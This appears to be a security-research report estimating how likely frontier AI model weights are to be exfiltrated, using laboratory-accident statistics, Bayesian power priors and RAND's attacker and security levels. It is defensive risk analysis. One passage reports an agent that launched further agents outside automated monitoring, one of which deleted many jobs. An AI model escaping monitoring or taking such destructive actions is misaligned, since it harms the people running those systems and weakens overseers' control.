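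People can also query a model without authorisation and without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### When headcount fails the doubling test

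Even when only people with access to the weights are counted, some security measures keep the risk of theft from rising in step with their number. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on the weights, but only on a server that limits how much data comes out. In its example, at most 50 accounts can each export one gigabyte a month. A single researcher would need 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months, or five months for a compressed copy a quarter of the size (own arithmetic). Under such a cap, going from 25 access holders to 50 barely changes the chance that someone acting alone takes a full copy.

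Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights can make the risk of theft grow faster than the number of employees. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights, a theft needs two such people, and they can find each other. The expected number of willing pairs is then about 0.5 among 1,000 employees and 2 among 2,000 (own arithmetic). The rule makes theft harder at either size, but doubling the staff quadruples the hazard. Outsiders can't tell how much protection the rule gives in practice, because Anthropic redacted a note attached to it.

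If a developer's controls prevent anyone from taking the weights without a colleague's help, an estimator can't just multiply the number of people with access by the laboratory rate of 5.7 per 100,000. Multiplying this way means treating each additional person as adding a similar risk, which is reasonable for people who each handle bacteria but much less so for people who can't take the weights alone.

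### Hours of access

Applying NIAID's rate of 1% per full-time worker-year to 5,000 access holders means assuming that each spends 2,000 hours a year handling the weights. Few people at an AI developer are likely to do that, since having permission to read a file doesn't mean opening it often.

The result is still far from the others after correcting the hours. If each access holder spent one hour a week with the weights for 50 weeks, the 5,000 people would amount to 125 full-time workers. The expected number of exfiltrations would be 1.2, and the chance of at least one would be 69%. To match the 1% given by the per-site rate, each person could spend only about 25 minutes a year with the weights (own arithmetic).

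Hours are a sensible unit for laboratory infections because every hour at the bench is another chance to spill or inhale something. They also make sense for accidental leaks, such as those caused by an engineer misconfiguring a server. But the risk of theft doesn't build up in the same way. Sending one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, so an insider who has had 1,000 hours of unrestricted access gains little from another 1,000.

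The length of a single session may matter more than the yearly total. Anthropic makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long an intruder can use a stolen session. It also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If those limits stretch a two-hour transfer to several days, the intruder has to get through many logins unnoticed.

Developers could in principle work out the hours from their access logs, but none appears to have published the figures. The logs may also be incomplete because AI agents now work alongside employees. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee set an agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and that agent started others that automated monitoring didn't cover either. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted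 a large number of jobs.

The commentary doesn't say whether those resources included model weights. But counting only the people with access would have missed all of these agents, and an agent that runs all year accumulates 8,760 hours, more than four full-time employees work in that time.

### Stored copies

A thief needs only one copy, so each additional copy is one more to protect. The number of copies depends on the developer's discipline. At level 2 of RAND's five security levels, researchers may copy the weights to other servers, and the company may not have tracked every copy. At level 3, staff keep the weights in a few central locations and can't make their own copies.

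The public can see where developers offer a model but not how many copies they hold. Anthropic's February inventory lists four ways to access Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model: the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's own service. Habryka inferred from the regions where customers can use Claude that its weights are in many of the three cloud companies' data centres. Even a developer with perfect records would have to decide whether a copy means a stored file or each group of chips that has loaded the model.

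Even an exact count of copies of the model weights could not be matched to a laboratory rate, because the records behind the 0.2% figure cover organisations, approved people and incidents, but not how many vials or cultures each site held. A rate per vial would be hard to interpret anyway, since laboratory workers catch infections by handling pathogens, not from sealed vials in a freezer.

The closest laboratory figure is a rate per shipment, based on one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers of select agents, or 0.03% per transfer. If the five developers together moved weights to a new location 100 times a year (an invented number), that rate would give a 2.9% chance of at least one loss per year. But the lost package was destroyed in shipping, not stolen. A developer that encrypts weights in transit, as RAND recommends starting at level 1 for transfers over the internet, could also lose a shipment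 without giving anyone a usable copy.

Copies also fail the doubling test when the same credentials protect them. Suppose a developer has 100 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 9.5%. If a thief can steal copies only by obtaining one administrator's login, and the chance of that is 0.1%, the chance of a loss is 0.1% whether there are 100 copies or 1,000 (own arithmetic).

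Counting separately controlled locations would be better than counting copies of the weights. A hundred copies spread over four cloud services, each with its own administrators and logins, present closer to four chances of a theft or leak than 100. Anthropic's reasoning supports this, since the company expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

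### Models held per year

A company with ten models has more that can be stolen than a company with one, and each new model adds files and permissions that someone could mishandle. But an intruder who gains access to where the weights are stored may take all ten models at once. In that case, the number of models affects the size of the loss much more than the probability of a loss.

Public product lists are also a poor guide to the number of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them, so counting both would count one set of weights twice. It is just as easy to undercount, because Anthropic's February inventory groups its internal models, fine-tuned models and small specialised models without giving the number of each.

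The models also differ in how well they are protected. In February Anthropic required its stricter security standard for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the less capable Haiku 4.5. Counting them equally would mix frontier weights with weights that might be easier to steal but less valuable to a thief. The laboratory rates have no unit that matches a count of models, since they aren't broken down by how many kinds of pathogen a site held.

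### A unit that nobody can count directly

Biosafety forecasters have a similar problem. The forecast of accidental pandemics that tended to overpredict when started from 1977 is based on "risky research units", the amount of research that could start a pandemic. According to the forecast, no good data on these units exist, so it uses the numbers of laboratory accidents, new BSL-4 laboratories and virology papers, which should grow in proportion to the units.

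The forecast doesn't depend on the size of a unit. If the world had carried out ten times as many units as assumed, each would carry a tenth of the risk, and the predicted number of pandemics would stay the same. For the ten years from 2024, the model predicts 1.2 accidental pandemics if research has caused one so far (the 1977 influenza) and 2.1 if COVID-19 was a second. The chance of at least one is 56% in the first case and 76% in the second.

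The weak point is the assumption that the indicators track the amount of risky research, which the author calls almost impossible to verify. Reported accidents are an especially doubtful indicator. American reports rose steeply between 2004 and 2010, probably because of outreach and new guidance, so an index based on them would show a boom in research that may never have happened. The number of virology papers, meanwhile, may have stopped growing.

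This method can compare laboratory research across decades because the unknown size of a unit cancels out. But comparing laboratories with AI developers requires knowing how many risky research units a year at OpenAI is equivalent to, which nobody knows.

Sites and access holders are therefore the only units with both a laboratory rate and at least a rough count at AI developers. The developer-year is the better main unit because anyone can count developers, and because controls such as output quotas weaken the link between headcount and theft. An estimator should also report the result per access holder, because if even a tenth of the laboratory risk grows with headcount, 1% a year is much too low for companies of this size.

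### Developers that fail together

Using the developer-year as the exposure unit does not settle whether developers' risks are independent. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of losing its weights in a year, a round figure five times the laboratory rate. The chance of at least one loss is 4.9% if the developers fail independently and 1% if they always fail together. The expected number of losses is 0.05 per year in both cases, because when they fail together, all five lose their weights in the same year.

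A simple formula covers the cases in between. Let p be each developer's chance of a loss, N the number of developers, and c the share of p that comes from causes that hit all of them at once. For small values of p:

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − c × p) × (1 − (1 − c) × p)^N

With p at 1%, N at five and half of the risk shared, the answer is 3.0% (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured c for AI developers, but past attacks on shared suppliers show that it isn't zero. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's own suppliers. According to RAND, the group gained access to 366 of Okta's customers.

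The SolarWinds attack suggests that c is also well below 1. Nevo said that the intruders could get into 18,000 organisations but picked about 200 for their value and attacked those one at a time. A frontier developer would probably be among such targets, but the intruders would still have to find and copy the weights at each company, and a company with effective defences could stop them there.

Developers also share cloud providers, so a provider that stole weights from its own data centres could take those of several developers. Microsoft's cloud, for example, runs models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would, within a year, think it worth trying to take another company's weights this way. A commenter replied that Amazon had designed its servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, and that outside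 reviewers had found no gaps. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of getting in. His 6% is a personal guess about an attempt, not a rate of successful thefts.

Outside testers are another possible link between developers, because a mistake in one tester's set-up can affect two of them in the same week. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with models from different developers. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. These models included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No weights are known to have left in these tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

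A loss at one developer can also make later losses less likely, because other developers would probably tighten their security. The pandemic forecaster expects laboratories to do the same after a confirmed leak. This response reduces the chance of two or more losses, but not the chance of at least one.

Dependence between developers also makes the four-year record less informative. If each developer has a 1% chance of a loss per year, 20 independent developer-years give an 18% chance of at least one loss. If the five developers always fail together, the chance is 3.9%, because the 20 developer-years contain only four independent observations (own arithmetic).

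## Estimating from very few developers

The five developers have had no known exfiltrations in 20 developer-years, or one if the LLaMA leak counts. Dividing events by exposure gives an annual rate of zero or 5% per developer, and neither estimate is very reliable. But the developers' record does rule out some high rates, and an estimator can combine it with the laboratory record.

### The rule of three

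Surgeons face the same problem with new operations. When keyhole surgery spread, some surgeons reported series of patients with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned them that a complication can happen even if it hasn't happened yet. They recommended a simple formula from the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has had the complication, the formula puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability at 3/n.

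The rule follows from the formula for the chance of no event. At a rate of r, the chance that E site-years pass without an event is exp(−r × E). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

exp(−r × E) = 0.05

r × E = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

r ≈ 3 / E

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. For 20 developer-years, the limit is 3/20, or 15% per developer-year. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for groups of more than 30 patients, because 3/n overstates the probability in smaller groups. The exact limit on the annual probability is 13.9% (own arithmetic), so the rule is still accurate enough here.

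Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out to Fouchier that a record of N years without an event doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in N. If the rate were one in 20 per developer-year, 20 developer-years would produce one event on average, and the chance of seeing none would be exp(−1), or 37%. At a rate of one in ten, the five developers would still have a 14% chance of seeing no events in that time.

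The clean record also does little to distinguish between the earlier rates. The chance of no event in 20 developer-years is 96% at the laboratory rate of 0.2%, and 33% at 5.5%, the sum of the laboratory and source-code rates. A clean record is therefore only about three times as likely under the lower rate, although the two rates differ by a factor of 27. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% would take 1,500 developer-years without an event, or 300 years for five companies (own arithmetic).

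All this assumes that the developers fail independently. If they always failed together, the upper limit would be 75% a year. One exfiltration in 20 developer-years would also raise the limit, to 24% if failures are independent (own arithmetic).

The 15% is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate would be a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule partly because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. In the illustrative case, a rate of 15% would mean a 95% chance of at least one exfiltration in the next four years, but four years without a known exfiltration give little reason to expect one.

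### Exfiltrations that stay hidden

The rule of three assumes that every exfiltration becomes known. If only a quarter do, 20 developer-years of observation are equivalent to five developer-years of complete observation. The upper limit on the true rate is then 3/5, or 0.6 per developer-year, which is a 45% chance of at least one exfiltration at a given developer in a year. At that rate, the five developers together would be expected to have had 12 exfiltrations in four years, with a 5% chance that none became public (own arithmetic).

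In general:

upper limit = 3 / (detection probability × exposure)

Delays in disclosure also raise the upper limit. Suppose every exfiltration becomes public, but only after 19 months, roughly the time from Linwei Ding's first uploads to Google's discovery of them. The last 19 months of the record then can't be counted, which leaves 29 months at five developers, or about 12 developer-years. The upper limit rises from 15% to 25% (own arithmetic).

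The quarter is an assumption. The known intrusions are a poor guide to the real figure because several of the intruders came forward, while a thief who wants to use the weights has good reason to keep quiet. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the company's main store of code. (OpenAI says the weights are not kept there.) The intrusion into Anthropic's Slack also became public through the firm responsible, a start-up called Cathedral Systems.

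In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with planting it. Copying weights leaves no such object to find, so it may be less likely to be detected.

### Adding the laboratory record

There is so little data on AI developers that estimating their rate of theft or leaks also requires the laboratory record. In the usual Bayesian method, the analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible rate is before seeing the new data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior to a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards.

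A gamma distribution makes it easy to update an estimate of how often events occur. It has two parameters, the shape, which acts like a count of events, and another that acts like an amount of exposure but is confusingly called the rate. The mean is the shape divided by the rate parameter. When new data arrive, the analyst adds the number of new events to the shape and the new exposure to the rate parameter.

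A laboratory-year is weaker evidence about AI than a developer-year, so the laboratory record must also be given less weight. The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the *power prior* in 2000 for cases like this, in which an old study is similar to a new one but not identical. It raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data are at each possible rate) to a power w between 0 and 1, called the borrowing weight. A weight of 1 treats the old data as if they came from the new study, and a weight of 0 discards them.

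For the illustrative case, the calculation has four steps:

1. Start from a gamma prior with shape 0.5 and rate 0. Up to a constant, it gives each possible rate r a plausibility of r^(−0.5).
2. Write down the likelihood of the laboratory record, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. It is proportional to r^4 × exp(−2,044 × r).
3. Raise that likelihood to the power w, which gives r^(4w) × exp(−2,044 × w × r). The weight has multiplied both the infections and the laboratory-years.
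4. Multiply by the likelihood of the developers' own record, r^x × exp(−20 × r), where x is the number of exfiltrations.

The result is another gamma distribution. Its shape is 0.5 + 4w + x, its rate is 2,044w + 20, and its mean is:

mean rate = (0.5 + 4w + x) / (2,044w + 20)

With a weight of 0.01 and no exfiltrations, the estimate is 0.54 / 40.44, or 1.3% per developer-year. At this weight, the analyst treats the laboratory record as if it were 20 developer-years with 0.04 events. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* uses the same method for a pilot study of 100 patients, multiplying the old counts by the weight before adding them to the prior.

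| Borrowing weight | Laboratory-years borrowed | Infections borrowed | Mean rate with no AI event | Mean rate with one AI event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,044 | 4 | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 204 | 0.4 | 0.40% | 0.85% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.04 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 7.5% |

All the rates in the table are this report's own calculations. The 2.5% at zero weight comes mostly from the starting prior. Analysts commonly set the prior's shape parameter to 0.5 when they have no information about a rate, but a shape of 1 is also defensible and would double the 2.5% to 5%. At full weight, the same change raises the mean only from 0.22% to 0.24%.

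Detection probabilities fit into the formula as well. Each one multiplies the exposure it applies to:

mean rate = (0.5 + 4w + x) / (2,044 × w × laboratory detection + 20 × AI detection)

The mean is 0.44% if the laboratory data get full weight, 3.5% if they get a weight of 0.01, and 10% if they get no weight (own arithmetic). These figures assume that half of laboratory infections and a quarter of exfiltrations become known, and that the public record shows no exfiltration.

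### The weight matters more than the developers' record

If the laboratory data are given full weight, one exfiltration raises the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.27%, because the developers account for just 20 of the 2,064 years of exposure. One exfiltration triples the estimate if the laboratory data are given no weight.

More years of observation would hardly change the full-weight estimate. If the five developers went 40 years without an exfiltration, it would fall only to 0.20%. If they instead lost one set of weights a year between them for ten years, the observed rate would be ten events in 50 developer-years, or 20%, yet the full-weight estimate would be 0.69% (own arithmetic). Nobody who saw a frontier model stolen or leaked every year would believe that figure, which is a good reason not to give the laboratory record full weight now.

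The full-weight estimate also looks far more precise than it is. Its 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 0.46%, while the interval at zero weight runs from nearly zero to 13% (own arithmetic). The full-weight interval is narrow because the analyst assumed that laboratories and AI developers have the same underlying rate. It accounts for chance variation in the number of infections but not for uncertainty about that assumption.

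*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for reducing the weight of old data. A very large old study can outweigh a small new one, and the two samples may differ. Both reasons apply here, but the second is the bigger worry for AI.

Lowering the weight makes the estimator less confident in the laboratory rate but doesn't adjust that rate for theft, because it shrinks the infections and the laboratory-years by the same proportion. An estimator who believes that theft makes exfiltration more common than infection needs evidence about theft. *The Power Prior*, by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, describes how to use several old datasets, each with its own weight. The source-code record of four events in 75 company-years could be one of them. With no AI event observed, giving that record a weight of 0.1 and the laboratory record 0.01 raises the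 mean from 1.3% to 2.0% (own arithmetic). This treats both records as evidence about one total rate, so it is an alternative to estimating the rates of accidents and thefts separately and adding them.

### Choosing the weight

Ibrahim and colleagues say that the weight is the only input to a power prior that requires subjective judgement, and they strongly recommend repeating the analysis with several values, including 0 and 1. In the illustrative case, the results at 0 and 1 differ by a factor of 11 with no event and 28 with one.

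An analyst could instead estimate the weight from the data, by giving it a prior and seeing which values fit both records best. But Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that a standard version of this method discounts the old data even when the two datasets agree perfectly.

The AI record is also too short to determine the weight. An estimator using full weight would have predicted beforehand a 96% chance of no exfiltrations in 20 developer-years, compared with 69% for one using a weight of 0.01. A record with no exfiltrations therefore favours full weight by only 1.4 to 1. For exactly one exfiltration, the predictions are 4% and 18%, which favours the weight of 0.01 by more than 4 to 1 (own arithmetic). The choice of weight would therefore depend on whether LLaMA counts as an exfiltration.

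Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the weight that best predicts the new data. When the analyst is estimating a single number, such as a rate, it is:

best weight = 1 / (2 × N × D + 1)

N is the number of old observations. D measures how much the old and new processes differ per observation and is zero if they are identical. For an old rate r₀ and a new rate r, D = r₀ × ln(r₀/r) − r₀ + r.

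If the true exfiltration rate is 2.5% and the laboratory rate is 0.2%, D is 0.018, and with 2,044 laboratory-years the best weight is about 0.013. If the exfiltration rate were only twice the laboratory rate, the best weight would be about 0.3 (own arithmetic). Even a modest difference justifies a large discount because the laboratory record is so long.

Reznik also shows that any difference between the two rates limits how much an analyst should borrow from the old dataset, however large it is. With rates of 0.2% and 2.5%, the limit is about 28 laboratory-years (own arithmetic). Data from ten times as many laboratories would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but not much more useful for AI.

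The formula is circular because it requires the exfiltration rate that the estimator is trying to find. Its derivation also assumes far more new data than 20 developer-years, so its results are only a rough guide here. But the weight doesn't need to be exact. Reznik finds that doubling the best weight reduces accuracy only slightly, and that knowing the difference between the two rates to within an order of magnitude is enough. An estimator who thinks exfiltration is about ten times as common as laboratory infection can reasonably use a weight near 0.01, but a weight near 1 is reasonable only for someone who believes the two rates are almost equal.

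### Five unequal developers

So far the calculation has given all five developers the same rate. Suppose instead that a determined attack in a given year has a 0.5% chance of success at four of them and an 8% chance at the fifth. An attacker who picks a developer at random has a 2% chance, the average of the five, but one who can tell which developer is weakest has an 8% chance. If the four stronger developers halved their risk, the average would fall to 1.8%, but the attacker who can identify the weakest would still have an 8% chance (own arithmetic with invented probabilities).

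An average across developers also doesn't account for how much attackers value each model. The least secure developer may have a weaker model, and a thief might accept a lower chance of success to get a better one.

We can't tell from the record which developer is weakest. Even if someone attacked it every year, the fifth developer in the example would have a 72% chance of getting through four years without a loss, so from the outside it would probably look as safe as the others. For any one developer with four years and no losses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/4, or 75%, on the yearly chance of a loss (own arithmetic).

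Other evidence does suggest that the five differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on general safety practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and an F for xAI (now SpaceXAI). Meta came fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the index's 37 indicators cover such things as governance and documented harms, so a company could score well and still store its weights carelessly.

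Reporting on security itself is less complete. The Indian Express cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now does. Nobody has published a comparable account of all five developers, and a developer may look worse only because its former employees talk to reporters.

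### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* gives each developer its own rate and assumes that the five rates come from a common distribution. Each developer's estimate falls between the mean of that distribution and the developer's own observed rate.

Suppose developers' rates follow a gamma distribution, which again keeps the arithmetic simple, with shape 0.5 and rate 25. Their mean is then 2% a year, with wide variation between developers. After four years, a developer with no exfiltrations has an estimated rate of 0.5/29, or 1.7%. If the LLaMA leak counts as an exfiltration, Meta's estimated rate is 1.5/29, or 5.2%. The simpler model would have raised the estimate for all five developers because of one company's leak.

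With a shape of 5 and a rate of 250, the group mean is still 2%, but the developers' rates vary much less. The estimates become 2.0% for a developer with no exfiltrations and 2.4% for Meta. The assumed spread also determines how high the worst developer's rate is likely to be. Before using any data, the highest of five rates averages about 5.5% under the wide distribution and about 3% under the narrow one (own arithmetic).

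An analyst could estimate the spread from data on dozens of developers and many events, but five developers with at most one event between them provide almost no information about it. The analyst therefore has to assume a spread, much as with the borrowing weight. The two judgements are closely related, since the more the true rates are thought to vary between studies, the smaller the borrowing weight should be. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, treat hierarchical modelling as the "gold standard" for combining studies and derive formal links between it and the power prior.

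The figures Khanna requested on attempted intrusions, if published for each developer, could give some evidence of how much the risk varies between developers before any of them loses a model. For example, the figures might show that one developer stopped every intruder at the first login while another let several reach its storage.

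## Adjusting for a threat that changes

An estimate based on American laboratories in 2004–2010 assumes that every laboratory-year carries the same risk. This is reasonable for accidental infection. *Brucella* doesn't become more infectious in response to better biosafety cabinets, and the American reports for 2023 and 2024 gave almost the same rate as the older record.

Theft is different, partly because the weights can become more valuable to a thief. Asked whether stolen weights would soon be out of date, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the weights might still give a country years of advantage. Someone who wanted to do harm with a dangerous model wouldn't care that a better one existed. *Threat Model*, a document on protecting AI systems from states, argues that frontier models will increasingly be valuable for the research they do inside the company, more than for serving customers.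 A rival state would then have a strong reason to steal the weights even if it could buy access to the public service.

Attackers also learn. RAND points out that states reuse the methods they develop, so the next operation costs much less than the first. Developers respond with better defences, which can lower the rate again.

### Adding up the yearly hazards

Let h₁ be the hazard rate per developer in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on up to year Y. For N developers:

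expected events = N × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_Y)

chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−expected events)

The estimator adds the yearly hazards, then converts the total to a probability. The table applies this to the five developers over four years, starting from a round 1% per developer-year (own arithmetic).

| How the hazard moves | Yearly hazard per developer | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
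|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% | 0.09 | 9% |
| Stays constant | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.20 | 18% |
| Doubles once, then halves each year | 1%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Doubles each year | 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% | 0.75 | 53% |

A hazard that rises and then falls gives nearly the same four-year probability as a constant hazard with a similar average, because the probability depends only on the total hazard over the period. If the hazard doubles every year, more than half of the expected events fall in the fourth year.

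The developers' own record doesn't show which of these paths is right. The chance of no event in four years is 82% with a constant hazard and 47% with a doubling one, so a clean record favours the constant hazard by only 1.7 to 1. The timing of the LLaMA leak is slightly more informative, if the leak counts. It happened in the first of the four years. That year would contain 53% of events if the hazard halved each year and 7% if it doubled (own arithmetic), which favours a halving hazard over a doubling one by 8 to 1. But this is one disputable event, and it resulted from sending weights to outsiders, a practice most frontier developers have since avoided.

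If the hazard is rising, a past average will also understate the risk for the coming year. With a borrowing weight of 0.01 and no exfiltrations, the combined estimate was 1.3% per developer-year. If the hazard stayed constant, the five developers would have about a 6% chance of at least one exfiltration in the coming year. If 1.3% was instead the average over four years in which the hazard doubled annually, and the doubling continued, next year's rate would be 5.5% and the chance for the five would be about 24% (own arithmetic).

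Only the theft part of the rate needs this adjustment. An estimator who uses 0.2% for accidental losses can keep that figure constant and add it to each year's theft hazard.

### RAND's attackers and defences

Explaining why the hazard changes, which a growth factor doesn't do, requires knowing who is attacking and what defences they face. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gives the most detailed public account of both. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and then held workshops where the experts could challenge one another's judgements.

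The report lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups. These vectors are routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, and they range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The report also sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation.

The experts scored each attacker's chance of success by each route from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at most 20%, and each higher score covers the next 20 percentage points. The last two columns below show this report's own count of those scores.

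| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Routes with at least a 60% chance | Routes with at most a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | 0 | 28 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 | 23 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 13 | 9 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 18 | 1 |
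| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 29 | 0 |

The number of promising routes for a thief rises by 11 between OC2 and OC3, the same increase as between OC4 and OC5, but the increase from OC2 to OC3 matters more for most developers. Bribing an employee, for instance, scores 1 for a lone professional (OC2) and 4 for a crime syndicate (OC3). Insiders also belong to OC3 because they start with access, although they have far less money and skill than a syndicate.

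Each attacker category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the defences likely to stop it. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security tools and the protection of a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, a managed store for encryption keys, reviews by outsiders |
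| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Critical protections built into hardware, security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Storage on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, eight independent layers |

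RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

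### From one rate to many

Each feasibility score covers only one step of an attack, so it is not the probability of theft. The experts counted a step as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. They also assumed the victim was an average technology company at SL1, which is probably less secure than a frontier developer.

An attack's chance of success depends on how many steps it takes and how many ways the attacker has to complete each one. If a theft takes four steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 24% of the time. If the attacker has three independent ways to complete each step, each with a 70% chance, it succeeds 90% of the time (own arithmetic). Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory and the second estimate for Kansas also multiplied the probabilities of separate steps, and critics attacked both for it.

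The OC3 score for each step is also the score of whichever actor in the category is best at that step. A syndicate may be good at finding software flaws and an insider at getting past the locks, so a single attacker may not be able to use all 13 promising routes.

The framework is more useful for its structure. In place of one rate for every developer, it gives a rate for each pairing of attacker and defence:

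rate at a developer = sum over attackers of (operations per year × chance that one operation succeeds against that developer's defences)

RAND supplies neither quantity but offers some guidance on the first. It estimates that the most cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. In the table below, one such operation a year targets the five developers combined, or 0.2 per developer. All the operation counts and success chances are invented. The table omits the two weakest attackers because every security level shown should stop them.

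| Attacker | Operations per developer-year | Success at SL2 | Success at SL3 | Success at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| OC4 | 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| OC5 | 0.02 | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| **Exfiltrations per developer-year** | | 12.6% | 3.7% | 0.85% |
| **At least one, five developers, four years** | | 92% | 52% | 16% |

At SL2, OC5 operations account for about an eighth of the expected thefts. At SL4 they account for 71%, although only one occurs every ten years across the five developers. Stronger defences stop the common attackers first, so a well-defended developer's remaining risk comes mainly from the attackers the experts disagreed about most.

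The table can also be used when developers have different security levels. If four of the five are at SL3 and one is at SL2, the chance of at least one exfiltration in four years is 67%, and the SL2 developer accounts for 46% of the expected exfiltrations (own arithmetic).

A developer's rate can change because its security changes or because attackers try more or less often. Suppose a developer moves from SL2 to SL3, which cuts its rate from 12.6% to 3.7%. If leading state groups meanwhile increase their attempts on it from one every five years to one a year, its rate rises back to 11.7% (own arithmetic). Someone who compared only the first and last rates would miss both the better security and the more frequent attempts.

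### Where the developers stand

No outside auditor appears to have published a security level for any of the five developers, so the available figures are informed guesses. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. She co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants American developers to be able to adopt SL5, but stressed that the estimate was her own.

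Other commentators give similar answers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most developers at SL2 to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes their security as roughly equivalent to SL3, a level not designed to stop states. These sources may well be repeating one another, or the same few conversations with security staff, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

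In their own documents, the developers mostly describe what they intend to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, including all five in the illustrative case, and lists model weight security among the elements those policies share. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's levels. It recommends roughly SL4 once a model can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and SL3 for models slightly short of that.

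Anthropic says it has already implemented its stricter standard. As described in 2025, the standard should protect the weights against most attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. It therefore seems to fall somewhat short of SL3 on insiders and does not seem intended to meet SL4.

None of the six areas that the Future of Life Institute grades is devoted to security, so the best evidence about practice comes from people who have worked at one of the companies. Five people familiar with OpenAI told The Indian Express that staff had warned about its security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The main complaint was that anyone who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The account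 concerns code and documents, and a company can be careless with those while guarding its weights well. But a developer at SL3 is supposed to protect its whole network, because an intruder can use one part of it to reach another.

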